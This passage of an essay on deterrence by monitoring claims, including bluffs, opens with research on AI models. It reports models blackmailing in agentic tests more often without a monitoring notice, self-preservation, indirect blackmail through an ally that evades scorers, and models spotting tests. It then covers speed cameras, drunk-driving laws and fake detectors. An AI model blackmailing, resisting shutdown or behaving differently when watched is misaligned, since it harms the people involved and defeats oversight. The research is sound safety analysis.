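### Obedience or calculation

A model that behaves better after reading "a compliance team will review your actions" may be weighing its chances of getting caught, or it may be reading the sentence as a polite order to follow the rules. *From 8B to Frontier* acknowledges that its data can't fully separate these explanations. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs with the monitoring notice but only 9% with the safety instruction, which the paper treats as a hint that the two work through separate mechanisms. This is weak evidence, because a vague order would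 also work less well than an explicit one.

The graded response in *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* is better evidence that models weigh the risk of detection, since a notice they read simply as an order to behave should work about as well at 5% as at 95%. But a model might also read a higher number as a more emphatic order. *From 8B to Frontier* proposes separating the two explanations by combining the monitoring notice with explicit permission to use any strategy. If the model still holds back, it is probably responding to the risk of detection.

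This distinction affects how long a bluff would last. A model that complies because it weighs the risk of being caught has a strong reason to change its behavior once it learns that the audits are fictitious. A model that treats the notice as an order has no such reason, but the developer could give that model the order openly and would not need the false claim.

### Artificial scenarios and newer models

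The most detailed evidence on stated odds comes from models released in 2025. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 0% or 1% in every condition, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions, so a notice had little or no misbehavior to reduce. These scores may partly reflect familiarity with the scenario, which Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified as a test.

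Newer models still misbehave in other settings. In a follow-up that summer, Anthropic (2026) looked for four other kinds of failure in models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, self-preservation ranged from 4% of episodes for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%. Suspecting a test did not always prevent this behavior. Kimi K3's reasoning described 95% of its recorded episodes as probable tests, but the model still showed self-preservation in 29% of them.

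The scoring can also miss blackmail. *Prism*, an investigation of the blackmail test by an automated research system, found that small changes to GPT-4.1's prompt led it to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking a trusted ally to do it. The test's built-in scorers missed this because they checked for the threat in an email to the victim. An audit notice also changes the prompt, so some of the measured decline in blackmail could be a shift to forms the scorers miss.

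### What later models may learn

The honeypot intruders could test the claim of surveillance at every login, but a language model usually can't, because it carries no memory from one conversation to the next unless the developer provides it. Blackmailing someone without being caught therefore doesn't make a model more likely to misbehave in later conversations, and the same false notice can keep working across many of them.

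False audit notices may become less effective on later models. Developers train new models on large amounts of public text, which may include papers that describe these notices and how models reacted to them. A later model could thus learn from thousands of tests it never ran, like the people in the earlier learning example who heard about the tests from one tester. This is a prediction, because no experiment has yet measured whether models trained on such accounts discount audit claims.

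Related evidence suggests that what a model has learned affects whether it accepts claims in a prompt. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that models set up to hide a goal often distrusted statements about oversight, but trusted them more after training on documents that supported them. Published accounts of lying could presumably reduce that trust.

### Whether developers should lie to models about oversight

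In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers it reasonable to mislead AI systems about the safety measures that constrain them, because those measures are harder to defeat if the model doesn't know what they are. That would include giving a model a false audit rate. He also wants to keep tests that give models fake opportunities to misbehave.

But Finnveden thinks developers can get most of the benefit without deceiving anyone, by telling models that some of what they have read about safety measures is false but not which parts. This resembles the deliberate vagueness that seemed to deter some people who thought the risk was low.

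Finnveden worries that routine deception could lead models to doubt later true statements. A company may one day want to offer a misaligned model something in exchange for revealing its goals or not hiding its abilities. A model that has met many invented scenarios would have good reason to assume that the offer is invented too. He therefore proposes that companies never deceive models about such deals, that they reserve a particular string of text for statements that are always true, and that they compensate models that were harmed by helping humans, especially when deception was involved.

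Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these proposals into rules for an imaginary company. The company would place especially important true statements between "honesty tags", remove the tags from anything users type, and log each use. A compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. Forethought wants companies to adopt such a policy early, so that discussion of it builds up on the internet and later models can learn from it. This public record could expose a bluff, so it would also make a truthful company more credible.

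Forethought says that a missing tag should not normally count as significant evidence of deception, and it wants companies to use the tags rarely. But if a company tagged its genuine audit rates, an AI model would have reason to doubt any untagged rate, as models of verifiable disclosure predict. The company would have to tag either all its true claims about monitoring or none of them.

Finnveden and Forethought both allow deceptive tests but reject false offers of cooperation. Gomez's review channel is close to that limit, because it offers the model a hearing in return for giving up blackmail. The situations in which Finnveden calls for honesty include asking models for consent and offering them alternatives. A company could invent its audit rate without breaking his rules, but it would probably break them if it promised a review and never held it.

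## Switched-off speed cameras, dummy police and short-lived crackdowns

Unlike a language model, which usually forgets each conversation, a driver who passes the same camera every morning remembers what happened last time. Road studies can therefore show whether a claim about monitoring still deters people who have had years to test it. Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a government changed a law or switched off a camera and researchers compared speeds or crashes before and after.

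### Britain's drunk-driving law of 1967

Britain's Road Safety Act took effect on October 9, 1967. It set a legal limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood and let the police demand a breath test from drivers who had an accident, broke a traffic law or appeared to have been drinking. The main penalty, losing one's license for a year, had existed since 1962, so the Act changed the certainty of punishment but not its severity.

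Ross (1981), in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, reports that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October 1967, after adjusting for the season. They barely changed during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. People drove as many miles and bought as much alcohol as before, but the share of drivers who admitted to drinking and driving fell from 60% to 48%.

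Very few of these drivers took a breath test. In 1970, the police gave about 70,000 tests in a country of 58 million people, compared with 93,000 in Los Angeles County, which had 7 million. Ross calculated that there was about one test for every two million vehicle miles. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year could expect a test once in 200 years. Drunk drivers faced a higher risk because the police chose whom to test, but Ross still considered the risk very low.

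Drivers thought the risk was much higher, although nobody had announced a false detection rate. This was partly because the government spent £350,000 on publicity and partly because the Act was so controversial. Courts acquitted drivers on technicalities. One ruling held that a man who reached home with the police chasing him was no longer driving, so they could not test him. Ross thinks these embarrassments helped, since every dispute put the breath test back in the news.

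The effect then wore off. The share of road deaths occurring between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. fell from 28.3% in the year before the Act to 21.3% in the year after. It then rose every year, reaching 26.2% in 1972–73, which undid 70% of the improvement. Among drivers killed in crashes, the share over the legal limit fell from 32% in 1967 to 20% in 1968, but rose to 33% by 1973 and 38% in 1975.

Ross argues that drivers gradually learned from experience that they had overestimated the risk. Police went from about 3,000 tests a month in 1967 to 7,000 or 8,000 by early 1971, so the effect faded while the true risk was rising, which supports his explanation. But Ross had no measurements of what drivers believed during those years, so he inferred the learning from the crash figures.

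British officials had a rival explanation, that people were drinking more because alcohol had become cheaper relative to their incomes. Ross replies that the Act had at first reduced drunk driving without reducing drinking, so people could have kept the two apart even as they drank more. This is a fair reply, but learning cannot explain all of the later figures. If drivers lost their fear of the breath test and returned to their old habits, the share of dead drivers over the limit would go back to 32%. Something else must have pushed it to 38%, and heavier drinking is an obvious candidate.

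The Act may also have had a slower effect that did not depend on fear. In *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain*, Snortum (1990) found that British drivers' behavior improved substantially during the 1970s and 1980s. Snortum attributes this to some combination of legal threat, public education and moral persuasion, but calls the evidence circumstantial. If this is right, an exaggerated threat can start a change in attitudes that outlasts the threat.

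### Crackdowns with and without publicity

In 1975, the chief constable of Cheshire, William Kelsall, tried to revive the Act in his county. For one week in July, his officers breath-tested every driver who had a crash or broke a traffic law late at night. They gave 284 tests and caught 38 drivers over the limit, compared with 31 tests and 13 drivers in the same period a year earlier. Nobody publicized the effort, and serious crashes did not fall.

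Kelsall repeated the exercise for most of September, and this time the public heard about it. Automobile clubs and local politicians protested that he was carrying out the random testing that Parliament had rejected. The drop in serious crashes was statistically significant. The July test lasted only a week, which is too short to prove that unpublicized tests don't work, but its result makes sense because drivers who hadn't heard about the extra tests had no reason to drink less.

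New Zealand had more enforcement than Britain and less alarming publicity. It adopted a similar law in 1969 and prosecuted drunk drivers at about three times the British rate, with convictions in at least 96% of cases. The main evaluation, by Paul Hurst, found no immediate effect like the one in Britain. Ross reads the same figures more favorably, because fatal crashes fell by 6% and the drop came entirely at night, but he agrees that the data are too sparse to be conclusive.

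Hurst suggests that New Zealand's publicity may have weakened the law. It appealed to social values and made little attempt to frighten anyone. It also told drivers that the police could test them only with good cause to suspect drinking. This honesty may have reduced deterrence by telling people how to avoid a test.

However, publicity could not keep the effect going. Ross found no case in any of the countries he reviewed where the deterrence seemed permanent. When police ran a campaign with a planned end, the benefits rarely outlasted it.

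Lawrence Sherman's *Police Crackdowns* (1990) found a similar pattern for a wider range of offenses. Of the 18 crackdowns he reviewed, 15 appeared to deter offenders at first. The effect of most long crackdowns then began to fade, sometimes even though the police kept up their efforts. But in several cases offending stayed down for a while after a crackdown ended. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move from one target to another. The police would leave each target before offenders learned the true risk, and would benefit from the offenders' continued caution. This strategy is the "psychological bluff" that Eeckhout and colleagues contrasted with their own model of crackdowns.

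A randomized trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan supports moving enforcement around. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, had some police stations hold drunk-driving checkpoints at the single best location and others rotate them among three locations. The rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25%. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, apparently because drivers learned where they were and took other roads.

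### Dormant cameras and covered cameras

Some speed cameras that no longer work look exactly like working ones, while others are obviously out of use, so they allow a closer look at what happens when a bluff is exposed. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, collected measurements from British road safety partnerships, the local bodies that ran the cameras. The table shows how speeds changed after cameras stopped working. The 85th percentile is the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed.

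| What drivers could see | Sites | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact housing, camera dormant for a year | 5 rural | 85th percentile up 0.4 to 1.1 mph at three sites, about 3 and 4 mph at the others |
| Camera visibly out of action for 2 to 8 months | 4 urban | Average up about 1.5 to 4 mph |
| Camera removed | 1 with a 60 mph limit | Average up 7.3 mph |
| Housing covered | 5 with a 60 mph limit, 1 with a 30 mph limit | Average up 2 to 18 mph |

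At the three rural sites where speeds barely changed, the 85th percentile speed had fallen by at least 11 mph when the cameras were installed. The switched-off cameras therefore kept about 90% or more of their effect for a year, and the share of drivers over the limit fell slightly. Where the partnership covered the housings, that share rose by 7 to 45 percentage points.

The contrast suggests that a switched-off camera can keep deterring speeding for a long time if drivers have to find out for themselves that it is off. As in the earlier learning example, drivers who comply learn nothing, and those who speed past learn only when no penalty notice arrives. But a cover over the housing shows everyone at once that the camera is off, including drivers who would never have risked speeding past it.

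This comparison is limited because the roads differed and the partnerships used different measures of speed. Allsop warns that such a small and haphazard set of sites can only be indicative. He also does not know how many drivers realized the rural cameras were dormant, and he suggests that differences in awareness may explain why speeds rose at two of the five sites.

At the urban sites, average speeds changed much less than the number of fast drivers. When one camera in a 30 mph zone was visibly out of action, the average rose by about 1.5 mph, but the number of vehicles exceeding 35 mph rose from 16 to 209 a day. Most drivers kept to almost the same speed, while a small group took advantage of the outage to drive faster.

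The camera signs seem to have deterred speeding on their own. At another 30 mph site, the partnership replaced a dead camera with an illuminated sign that warned speeding drivers but could not fine them. About 750 vehicles a day exceeded 35 mph while the old camera signs were still up, and more than 1,000 did after the signs came down. The surveys of drivers in Eastleigh had already shown that camera signs without cameras could raise the perceived risk.

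Part of a camera's effect can also persist after it stops working. One site had about 3,000 speeding vehicles a day before it got a camera in 2004, and about 60 while the camera was working. In August 2010, with the camera out of action, there were about 600. That was ten times as many as with a working camera, but four-fifths of the original reduction remained. Some of the remaining reduction probably reflects a general decline in speeding in Britain's 30 mph zones.

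### Two counties that announced a switch-off

Oxfordshire switched off its cameras at the start of August 2010 after the county council withdrew funding. Officials monitored two roads for the next five days and found that speeding had risen by as much as 88%, according to Road Safety GB's *Speeding increases as cameras are turned off* (2010). The council's leader objected that this covered only two of 72 sites. But *Rise in speeding offences leads to return of Oxfordshire cameras* (McDonnell, 2011) reports that a month after the switch-off, the rate of offenses at camera sites was 2.9 times the rate with working cameras. The cameras came back on in April 2011.

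Allsop describes a similar increase at five 30 mph sites where a partnership had publicized the deactivation. At three of the sites, the number of vehicles fast enough to risk a penalty rose from about 60 a day in August 2009 to about 180 a day in August 2010, three weeks after the switch-off. Allsop does not name the partnership, but the timing matches Oxfordshire's, so these may be some of the same cameras.

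The outcome seems to have been different in Northamptonshire, which switched off its cameras in 2011 but left the housings standing. Road Safety GB's *Cameras may have ‘deterrence effect’ even when switched off* (2016) describes a study in which Richard Owen of the research group Road Safety Analysis compared casualties in the four years before and after the switch-off.

| | Four years before | Four years after | Change |
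|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or seriously injured at camera sites | 29 | 16 | −45% |
| Killed or seriously injured elsewhere in the county | 1,628 | 1,193 | −27% |
| All casualties at camera sites | 90 | 71 | −21% |
| All casualties elsewhere in the county | 7,293 | 5,189 | −29% |

Neither difference between the camera sites and the rest of the county was statistically significant. Owen says local motorists had been told about the switch-off and concludes that fixed cameras deter drivers whether or not they are operating.

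The two results are compatible, because Oxfordshire counted offenses and Northamptonshire counted casualties, and offenses can rise sharply without a detectable rise in casualties. Allsop cites research in which deaths and serious injuries on urban roads vary with slightly more than the square of average speed. If the average rose from 25 to 26.5 mph, serious casualties would increase by about 12%. At the Northamptonshire sites, that would mean two or three extra in four years, too few to distinguish from chance. Yet at two of Allsop's urban sites, an increase of about 1.5 mph came with seven to 13 times as many drivers above 35 mph.

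The Northamptonshire numbers are also small. If each casualty is treated as an independent event, the data are consistent with anything from a 59% fall to a 39% rise in serious casualties at the camera sites, relative to the rest of the county, so they do not rule out some loss of deterrence.

The casualty count after the Northamptonshire switch-off is evidence against a total collapse. Allsop's estimates imply that a typical camera site in 2007–2009 would have had about 75% more serious casualties without its camera. If the Northamptonshire cameras had been typical and had lost their whole effect, there would have been about 37 serious casualties in the four years after the switch-off instead of 16. So either the housings continued to slow drivers down or the cameras had never reduced casualties as much there as elsewhere. Speed measurements could show which, but Owen had none.

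Time may also have helped, since the Oxfordshire measurements come from the first month, when the announcement was fresh, while the Northamptonshire casualties cover four years. Over that period, some drivers would have forgotten the news, and others would have moved to the county or passed through without hearing it. Regular drivers may have kept braking out of habit. This would fit the site where four-fifths of the improvement remained, but neither county tested it directly.

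The deterrence rule suggests another reason why a discredited camera might keep deterring drivers. Slowing down for a few hundred yards takes only seconds, so drivers gain very little by speeding past a camera, and a tiny chance of being caught is enough to deter them. A driver who is 95% sure that the camera is off may still brake. Obeying the 1967 Act required much more, such as drinking less at the pub or finding another way home. That may be why the breath test stopped deterring drivers within a few years, while some still slowed down for empty camera boxes.

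News about cameras in general also leaves drivers in more doubt than news about a particular camera. In November 2017, newspapers and broadcasters reported that many of Britain's fixed cameras were off. Highways Magazine reported that 1,486 of 2,838 were active, so a driver who read this and knew nothing about the local cameras would still expect about an even chance that the next one was on. Police Professional's *Speed camera data* (2017) reports that chief officers had no imminent plans to centralize control of the cameras, despite road safety groups' dismay at the figures.

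Many cameras were still inactive after the publicity. CV Show News' *Safety concerns as speed cameras lie idle* (2024) describes a later survey in which 13 police forces reported that 46% of their cameras were inactive, including all eight in Northamptonshire. The company behind the survey sells speed camera detectors, so it has an interest in the subject, but its figure is close to the one from 2017.

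### Dummy police in Belgium

In 2014, police in the Belgian town of Zaventem put up life-sized, flat dummies of officers and police vehicles at dangerous spots. The European Transport Safety Council's *‘Dummy’ police can cut speeding* (2015) reports that speeding violations halved while a dummy was in place and rose again when the police took it away. Average speeds also fell.

A real patrol probably deters speeding better than a bluff. At four of Allsop's sites, fewer than 20 vehicles exceeded the enforcement threshold in six hours when a camera van was present, compared with 80 to 170 when it was absent. This is a drop of at least 75%, although the roads and the definition of speeding differed. The effect also faded once the van left.

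Speeding may have risen after the Belgian dummies disappeared because drivers saw that the officer was gone, not because they had realized he was fake. If they had realized it, speeding would have risen while the dummies were still standing, and the published summary gives no figures for that. Drivers probably do find out quickly, however, because a flat officer looks real only from a distance. A driver who passes one learns within seconds that it is fake, without having to speed and wait to see whether a penalty letter arrives.

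The Belgian researchers recommended moving the dummies often to keep drivers surprised. This should slow drivers' learning about each location, as it did with the checkpoints in Rajasthan, but those checkpoints all had real officers. Drivers who see dummies in several places may begin to doubt real officers too. The researchers also suggested combining the dummies with other methods and comparing them with real officers and cameras, which would help limit that doubt.

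### Sweden's part-time cameras

Sweden gets lasting results from cameras it openly runs only part of the time. Swedish Police's *Traffic Violations*, a public information page, explains that staff in the northern town of Kiruna can turn the cameras on and off. It says their decisions do not depend on how busy or dangerous a road is, so drivers cannot tell from the traffic when a camera is likely to be on. In The Local's *Police caught by speed cameras* (2009), an officer whose colleagues often set off the cameras on emergency calls says the cameras "are not all always turned on, fortunately".

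Drivers in Sweden can easily find out everything about the speed camera system except whether a particular camera is on at that moment. Lundberg's *The Swedish traffic safety camera system* lists the system's principles, which include a sign before every camera, no hidden cameras, a public list of locations and a fixed number of photographs per year. Unlike many British housings, every Swedish cabinet contains a camera.

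Neither Lundberg nor the police page gives what share of the time the cameras are active. An internal Swedish Police audit, *Granskning av ATK* (2020), gives some idea of how rarely they catch anyone. The police handled about 276,000 camera cases in 2019, of which 10,800 came from mobile units. The rest came from about 1,800 fixed cameras, an average of about 147 cases per camera, or one every two and a half days.

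This implies a low detection rate. Lundberg says the cameras stand on roads with more than 4,000 vehicles a day, or about 2,000 in each direction. If just 1% of the drivers facing a camera break the limit, that makes 7,300 violations a year, and 147 would be 2% of them. The true rate could be higher if most of these drivers exceed the limit by too little to trigger the camera. It could be lower if more than 1% of drivers speed, which is consistent with the Swedish Transport Administration's *Speed Management*, which puts the share of speeding vehicles at the cameras below 5%.

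Hels, Kristensen and colleagues (2010) report in the Danish study *Automatisk hastighedskontrol* that only 30% of Swedish speed camera photographs led to a fine at the time. In Sweden the driver is legally responsible for speeding, and the car's owner does not have to say who was driving, so the case may end if the photograph is unclear.

Scotland is more open about how long its cameras run. According to Transport Scotland's *Annex A*, 55 cameras covered 153 fixed sites in 2023/24 and ran for 238,852 hours, so the average site was live about 18% of the time. A driver who looked this up would know the average chance that a fixed site was live, but not which sites were live that day.

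Limited staff are one reason for running cameras part-time. Hels and colleagues argue that the number of photographs should match the number of cases officials can process, because drivers would otherwise see the camera flash and never receive a fine. In their cost-benefit calculation for a possible Danish system, cameras active 15% of the time would produce benefits worth 1.4 times their cost. Cameras active all the time would produce benefits worth only 0.3 times their cost, because processing so many fines would be expensive.

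But the effect on speeds in that calculation comes from a trial with much more monitoring. In 2009, the Danish police rotated six cameras among ten posts, so each post could have been live up to 60% of the time. Average speeds on main roads fell by 12% on weekdays, stayed down throughout the year and rose again after the trial ended. It is unclear whether Danish drivers would have slowed down as much if the posts had been live only 15% of the time.

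Sweden's experience suggests that speed cameras can deter speeding even when they are seldom active. Vadeby and Howard, in *Speed Cameras in Sweden*, compared average speeds at 85 locations before the cameras arrived and at three later points up to 2016. Speeds fell by 4 to 10 km/h near the cameras and by 2 to 4 km/h on the stretches between them, which were usually about 5 km long. The reduction lasted for the whole period, unlike the effect of the 1967 Act. Deaths on the monitored roads fell by 39% after allowing for the general improvement in road safety, according to Trafikverket's *Automatisk trafiksäkerhetskontroll (ATK)* (2025).

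One likely reason is that the police had made no false claim for drivers to discover. A driver who speeds past a Swedish camera without being fined learns only that it was off that day, which the police had already said was possible. Drivers also keep getting fined. The police planned to add 1,000 cameras and estimated that they would then need to process 420,000 cases a year to maintain the deterrent effect. That is 150 per camera, almost exactly the 2019 level, so they evidently did not expect the cabinets alone to deter speeding.

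Some of the effect does not depend on fines. Vadeby and Howard found that motorcyclists, whom the system cannot fine, also obeyed the limit more often after the cameras arrived, though they improved less than car drivers did. The motorcyclists may not have known that they were exempt, or they may have been following slower traffic. The signs and cabinets also remind people of the limit, even when the camera is off.

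Matts-Åke Belin of the Swedish Transport Administration told ITS International that the Australian state of Victoria had instead tried to make drivers feel they could be caught at any time. He considers this approach successful but says the momentum has to be maintained. He also says that Australians, unlike Swedes, dispute the motives behind speed enforcement. More than 70% of Swedes support the cameras, according to the administration, and people who agree with a rule have less reason to look for gaps in its enforcement.

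## Detector vans, fake bomb detectors and voice lie tests

Swedish police already admit that many of their speed cameras are off, so nobody can expose the cameras as a bluff. Outsiders have checked much stronger claims about three other technologies: British television detector vans, handheld bomb detectors sold to Iraq and Thailand, and lie-detecting software in British benefit offices. In a fourth case, British police planted fake criminal websites and then revealed the trick themselves.

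### Television detector vans

British households need a license to watch live television or the BBC's iPlayer service. The license has cost £180 a year since April 2026. The BBC's contractors collect the money under the name TV Licensing, and have long warned that their vans can find people who watch without paying. According to TV Licensing's *How do the detector vans work?*, the vans carry a range of detection tools, some so secret that engineers working on one method don't know how the others work. Haliti (2026) repeats this in *Warning issued for TV License vans as fees may increase* and adds that the vans can detect a television at a targeted address within minutes.

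The National Audit Office (2016), which audits British public spending, reported that the BBC had a fleet of detector vans, though many people believe the vans don't exist or don't work. media.info's *Checking you've paid for your TV licence* quotes another passage from the audit, in which BBC staff showed the auditors under controlled conditions that they could detect viewing on a range of devices other than television sets.

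Media.info suggests that the vans probably do this with an optical detector. A large lens collects light that has bounced off the walls of a room and escaped through the window, and a sensor turns the light's flicker into an electrical signal. Software then estimates how likely the source is to be a broadcast. The detector would presumably fail if the curtains were thick or the room was at the back of the house. The auditors' demonstration is good evidence that the equipment can work, but it doesn't show how often the equipment would succeed on an ordinary street or flag the wrong household.

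*BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011), a post on a campaign blog hostile to TV Licensing, reproduces a freedom of information response in which the BBC confirmed that TV Licensing had not, to date, used detection evidence in court. The BBC explained that officers use a detector reading to apply for a search warrant and then prosecute with whatever they find inside. The response therefore doesn't show that the vans fail. The National Audit Office's *The BBC* (2002) had already noted that officers with a van reading would still need further evidence for a prosecution.

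The vans' coverage looks much weaker than their technology. *BBC Releases TV Licensing Detection Statistics* (2016), from the same blog, is based on an internal document that the BBC released by mistake. The document records only 116 requests to use detection equipment in the year to March 2015, with 115 in England, one in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland or Wales. Officials may have refused some of them. At least 1.3 million premises were probably evading the fee at the time, so fewer than one in 10,000 could have faced a detector.

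The BBC had fought to keep such figures private. The Register (2008) reported that the BBC would not say how many vans it had because doing so would damage public perception of their effectiveness. The Information Commissioner's Office (2013), which enforces freedom of information law, let the BBC withhold the number of working vans and of search warrants. The Office cited an earlier tribunal's concern that the number of warrants would help evaders judge their chances of being caught. The First-tier Tribunal (2012) let the BBC refuse to say whether it tried to detect unlicensed online viewing, reasoning that "uncertainty itself encourages compliance."

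If 116 requests a year is typical, the BBC's secrecy is close to a bluff, because it relies on people imagining far more detection than exists. But the officials who ruled in the BBC's favor had seen confidential evidence and may have had better reasons than they could publish.

They assumed in their rulings that disclosure would lead more people to evade the fee, and the later disclosures provide a rough test. According to the National Audit Office (NAO), the estimated evasion rate stayed between 5% and 6% for the six years to 2014–15, so the 2011 answer about court evidence had no visible effect. The estimate rose to between 6.2% and 7.2% in 2015–16, but the NAO's *TV licence fee collection* (2017) attributes this mainly to a correction in the number of homes that use a television. After the figure of 116 came out, the rate was 6.91% in 2016–17 and 7.04% in 2017–18, which the NAO describes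 as no significant change.

This test could easily have missed a real effect. The BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement for the Year Ending 31 March 2013* (2013) explains that the estimate is reliable only to the nearest whole percentage point. One point was then worth about £37 million, or 250,000 licenses, so tens of thousands of households could have stopped paying without a detectable change in the estimate. The audience data behind the earlier estimates also undercounted homes with televisions, which may have hidden a gradual rise in evasion. Most viewers had probably never read the campaign blog where both disclosures appeared.

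Evasion is now much higher, at 12.29% for 2024–25 and 11.93% for 2025–26, according to the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026). Follow-through has weakened, with convictions falling from 128,894 in 2000–01 to 16,489 in 2025. But viewers have also moved to streaming services, and the BBC has changed its data source again, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to people being less afraid of getting caught. The BBC says it cannot isolate the effect of its enforcement.

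The disclosures did so little perhaps partly because enforcement never depended much on the vans. Evaders who dismissed the vans still had good reason to fear a visit from an officer. TV Licensing has a database showing which addresses have no license. According to the National Audit Office's 2002 report, its officers made 3.2 million visits in 2000–01 and caught 398,000 suspected evaders. The BBC estimated that 1.25 million premises were unlicensed at the time. Officers told the auditors that knocking on doors was the only effective control.

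By the deterrence rule, even this enforcement was too weak to explain why most households paid. A color license cost £104 in 2000–01, while a convicted evader paid an average of about £141 in fines and costs. Evasion would have saved money on average unless the yearly chance of conviction exceeded 74%, and the actual chance was about 10%. Households must also have paid out of habit, honesty or fear of a court appearance. TV Licensing's advertising played on that fear. Its 2000 campaign, "Seeds of Doubt," gave people a stronger impression that "they're watching you" than an earlier campaign had.

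### Bomb detectors that detected nothing

The ADE 651 was a plastic handgrip with a swiveling metal antenna and no battery. James McCormick, a British businessman, claimed it could detect explosives, drugs and other substances up to a kilometer away. The user inserted a card supposedly tuned to the target substance and walked past a vehicle, and the antenna was meant to swing toward any of the substance hidden there. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on the devices and used them at checkpoints across Baghdad. Thailand's army and police bought hundreds of GT200s, a similar wand, from another British seller, Gary Bolton.

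Neither device could detect anything. The antenna swung because of small, unconscious movements of the operator's hand, as a dowsing rod does. An operator who already suspected a car would therefore tend to see the antenna point at it, which made the devices convincing to their users.

Scientists could have found out in an afternoon whether the detectors worked, and some already had. In 2002, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested an earlier wand from Bolton's company and found that it did no better than chance. The test was double-blind, meaning that neither the operator nor the supervisor knew where the sample was. In February 2010, the Thai government ran 20 trials in which GT200 operators had to find explosives hidden in one of four boxes. They chose correctly four times, while guessing would give an average of five.

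Journalists brought the Iraqi case to public attention. The New York Times reported in November 2009 that two of its Baghdad employees had driven two rifles and ammunition undetected through nine checkpoints that used the device. In January 2010 the BBC program Newsnight had a Cambridge laboratory examine one of the cards, which contained only the kind of tag shops use to prevent theft. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan that month. In 2013, English courts convicted both sellers of fraud and sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison and Bolton to seven.

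Security forces kept using the wands at checkpoints after they were exposed as fakes. Thailand's government stopped buying the GT200 after the test, but the army chief defended the device and some units kept using it. Iraqi police carried the ADE 651 until July 2016, when the prime minister ordered them to stop after a truck bomb killed around 300 people in the Karrada district of Baghdad.

No one measured whether the wands deterred bombers, although deterrence was one argument for keeping them. A bomber who believed in the device might choose another target or give up, just as drivers can slow down for flat dummies of police officers. But major attacks continued while the wands were in use. In October 2009, bombers killed about 155 people in central Baghdad after bringing in explosives on roads where police normally used the device. Insurgents could also easily test a checkpoint by sending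 a car through with a hidden rifle, as the newspaper's employees in effect did.

The deterrence argument also omits the wands' effect on the guards. An empty camera housing may slow drivers down without making any police officer less careful. Iraqi police, however, waved a wand at a car instead of searching it or fetching a dog, so the wands replaced checks that could have found bombs. The general in charge of Iraq's bomb squads told The New York Times that the wand took seconds while dogs were slow, and that putting dogs at all 400 of Baghdad's checkpoints would turn the city into a zoo.

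Suppose a hand search finds 30 of every 100 bombs and a wand finds none. The wand would have to deter 30 of every 100 bombers just to match hand searches that deterred nobody, and more than 30 if hand searches deter some bombers too. A worthless detector can therefore be worse than no detector if guards would otherwise have done something useful.

It also matters who was bluffing. McCormick and Bolton deceived their customers, and a guard who believed them was making an honest mistake when he told drivers that the wand worked. After 2010, officials who knew about the tests and still sent guards out with the wands were bluffing, and they misled their own guards too. The sellers were prosecuted for fraud, much as regulators have since penalized some companies for false claims about AI, but only after the devices had been in use for years.

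### Lie detection in benefit offices

British officials used voice risk analysis, which is related to the software in the Oklahoma jail study, to try to identify dishonest benefit claimants by telephone. The software measured features of a caller's voice and supposedly detected the stress of lying. Callers were told that the system was in use. Officials could ask high-risk callers for more evidence and process low-risk claims faster.

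Harrow, a London council that began using the software in 2007, reported savings of about £110,000 in the first three months. The Department for Work and Pensions then funded trials with about two dozen councils, at a cost of more than £2 million.

Savings are a poor test of such a tool. Some claimants would have dropped out or reported a change in their circumstances at any review, even without the software. Others may have confessed because they believed in it, as participants did with the sham lie detectors. A council that credits the software with all the money it stops paying counts both groups, and the total would be much the same if the software gave random scores.

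In 2007 the Swedish phoneticians Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda argued in a journal article that voice lie detectors, including the one used in the British system, had no scientific basis. The publisher withdrew the article from its website after the manufacturer threatened legal action. This made their claim harder to check, because anyone planning a similar study now had to consider the risk of a lawsuit.

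In its own trials, the department compared the software's verdicts with what officials later found out about the claims. The results varied from site to site. In 2010 the department concluded that it could not show that the technology worked effectively and consistently with benefit claims, and decided against using it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether claimants lied more after that. The Guardian reported in 2014 that some councils were still using voice analysis, mostly to check discounts on local property tax. The software may have been worth paying for because callers believed it worked, even if its scores were useless. But a council that speeds up the claims of callers rated "low-risk" repeats the mistake of the Baghdad checkpoints on a smaller scale, because a wrong score removes a check that might have caught the lie.

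### Police who advertised their own trap

In March 2023 Britain's National Crime Agency announced that it had been running fake websites that offered cyberattacks for hire. Real sites of this kind, known as booters, let a customer pay a small fee to flood someone else's website or internet connection with traffic until it fails. Investigators collected the details of anyone who registered on a fake site but carried out no attacks. The agency said several thousand people had visited the sites, and that it or local police would contact British users and pass information about foreign ones to police abroad.

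The announcement was true but incomplete. The agency revealed one of its fake sites but refused to say how many others there were or how long they had been running. It told potential customers that they could no longer be sure who was behind any such service. That claim didn't depend on a high detection rate, because a handful of fake sites could make people suspicious of all the others. The agency didn't need to give a false number.

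Testing the claim was risky for customers. An intruder could ignore the honeypot notice and see that nothing happened, but someone who registered on a suspicious booter to find out whether it was real might have given the police an email address. An experienced customer could still learn something, because a site that actually carries out an attack is unlikely to belong to the police. But real booters were also risky, because police regularly seize them and a seized site can hold records of everyone who used it.

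The best evidence on behavior comes from *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study by Vu and colleagues of an international campaign against booters that combined fake sites with two waves of seizures. Attacks fell 20% to 40% after the first wave, in December 2022, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave, in May 2023, came after the National Crime Agency's announcement and made little difference. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they attracted far fewer visitors than before.

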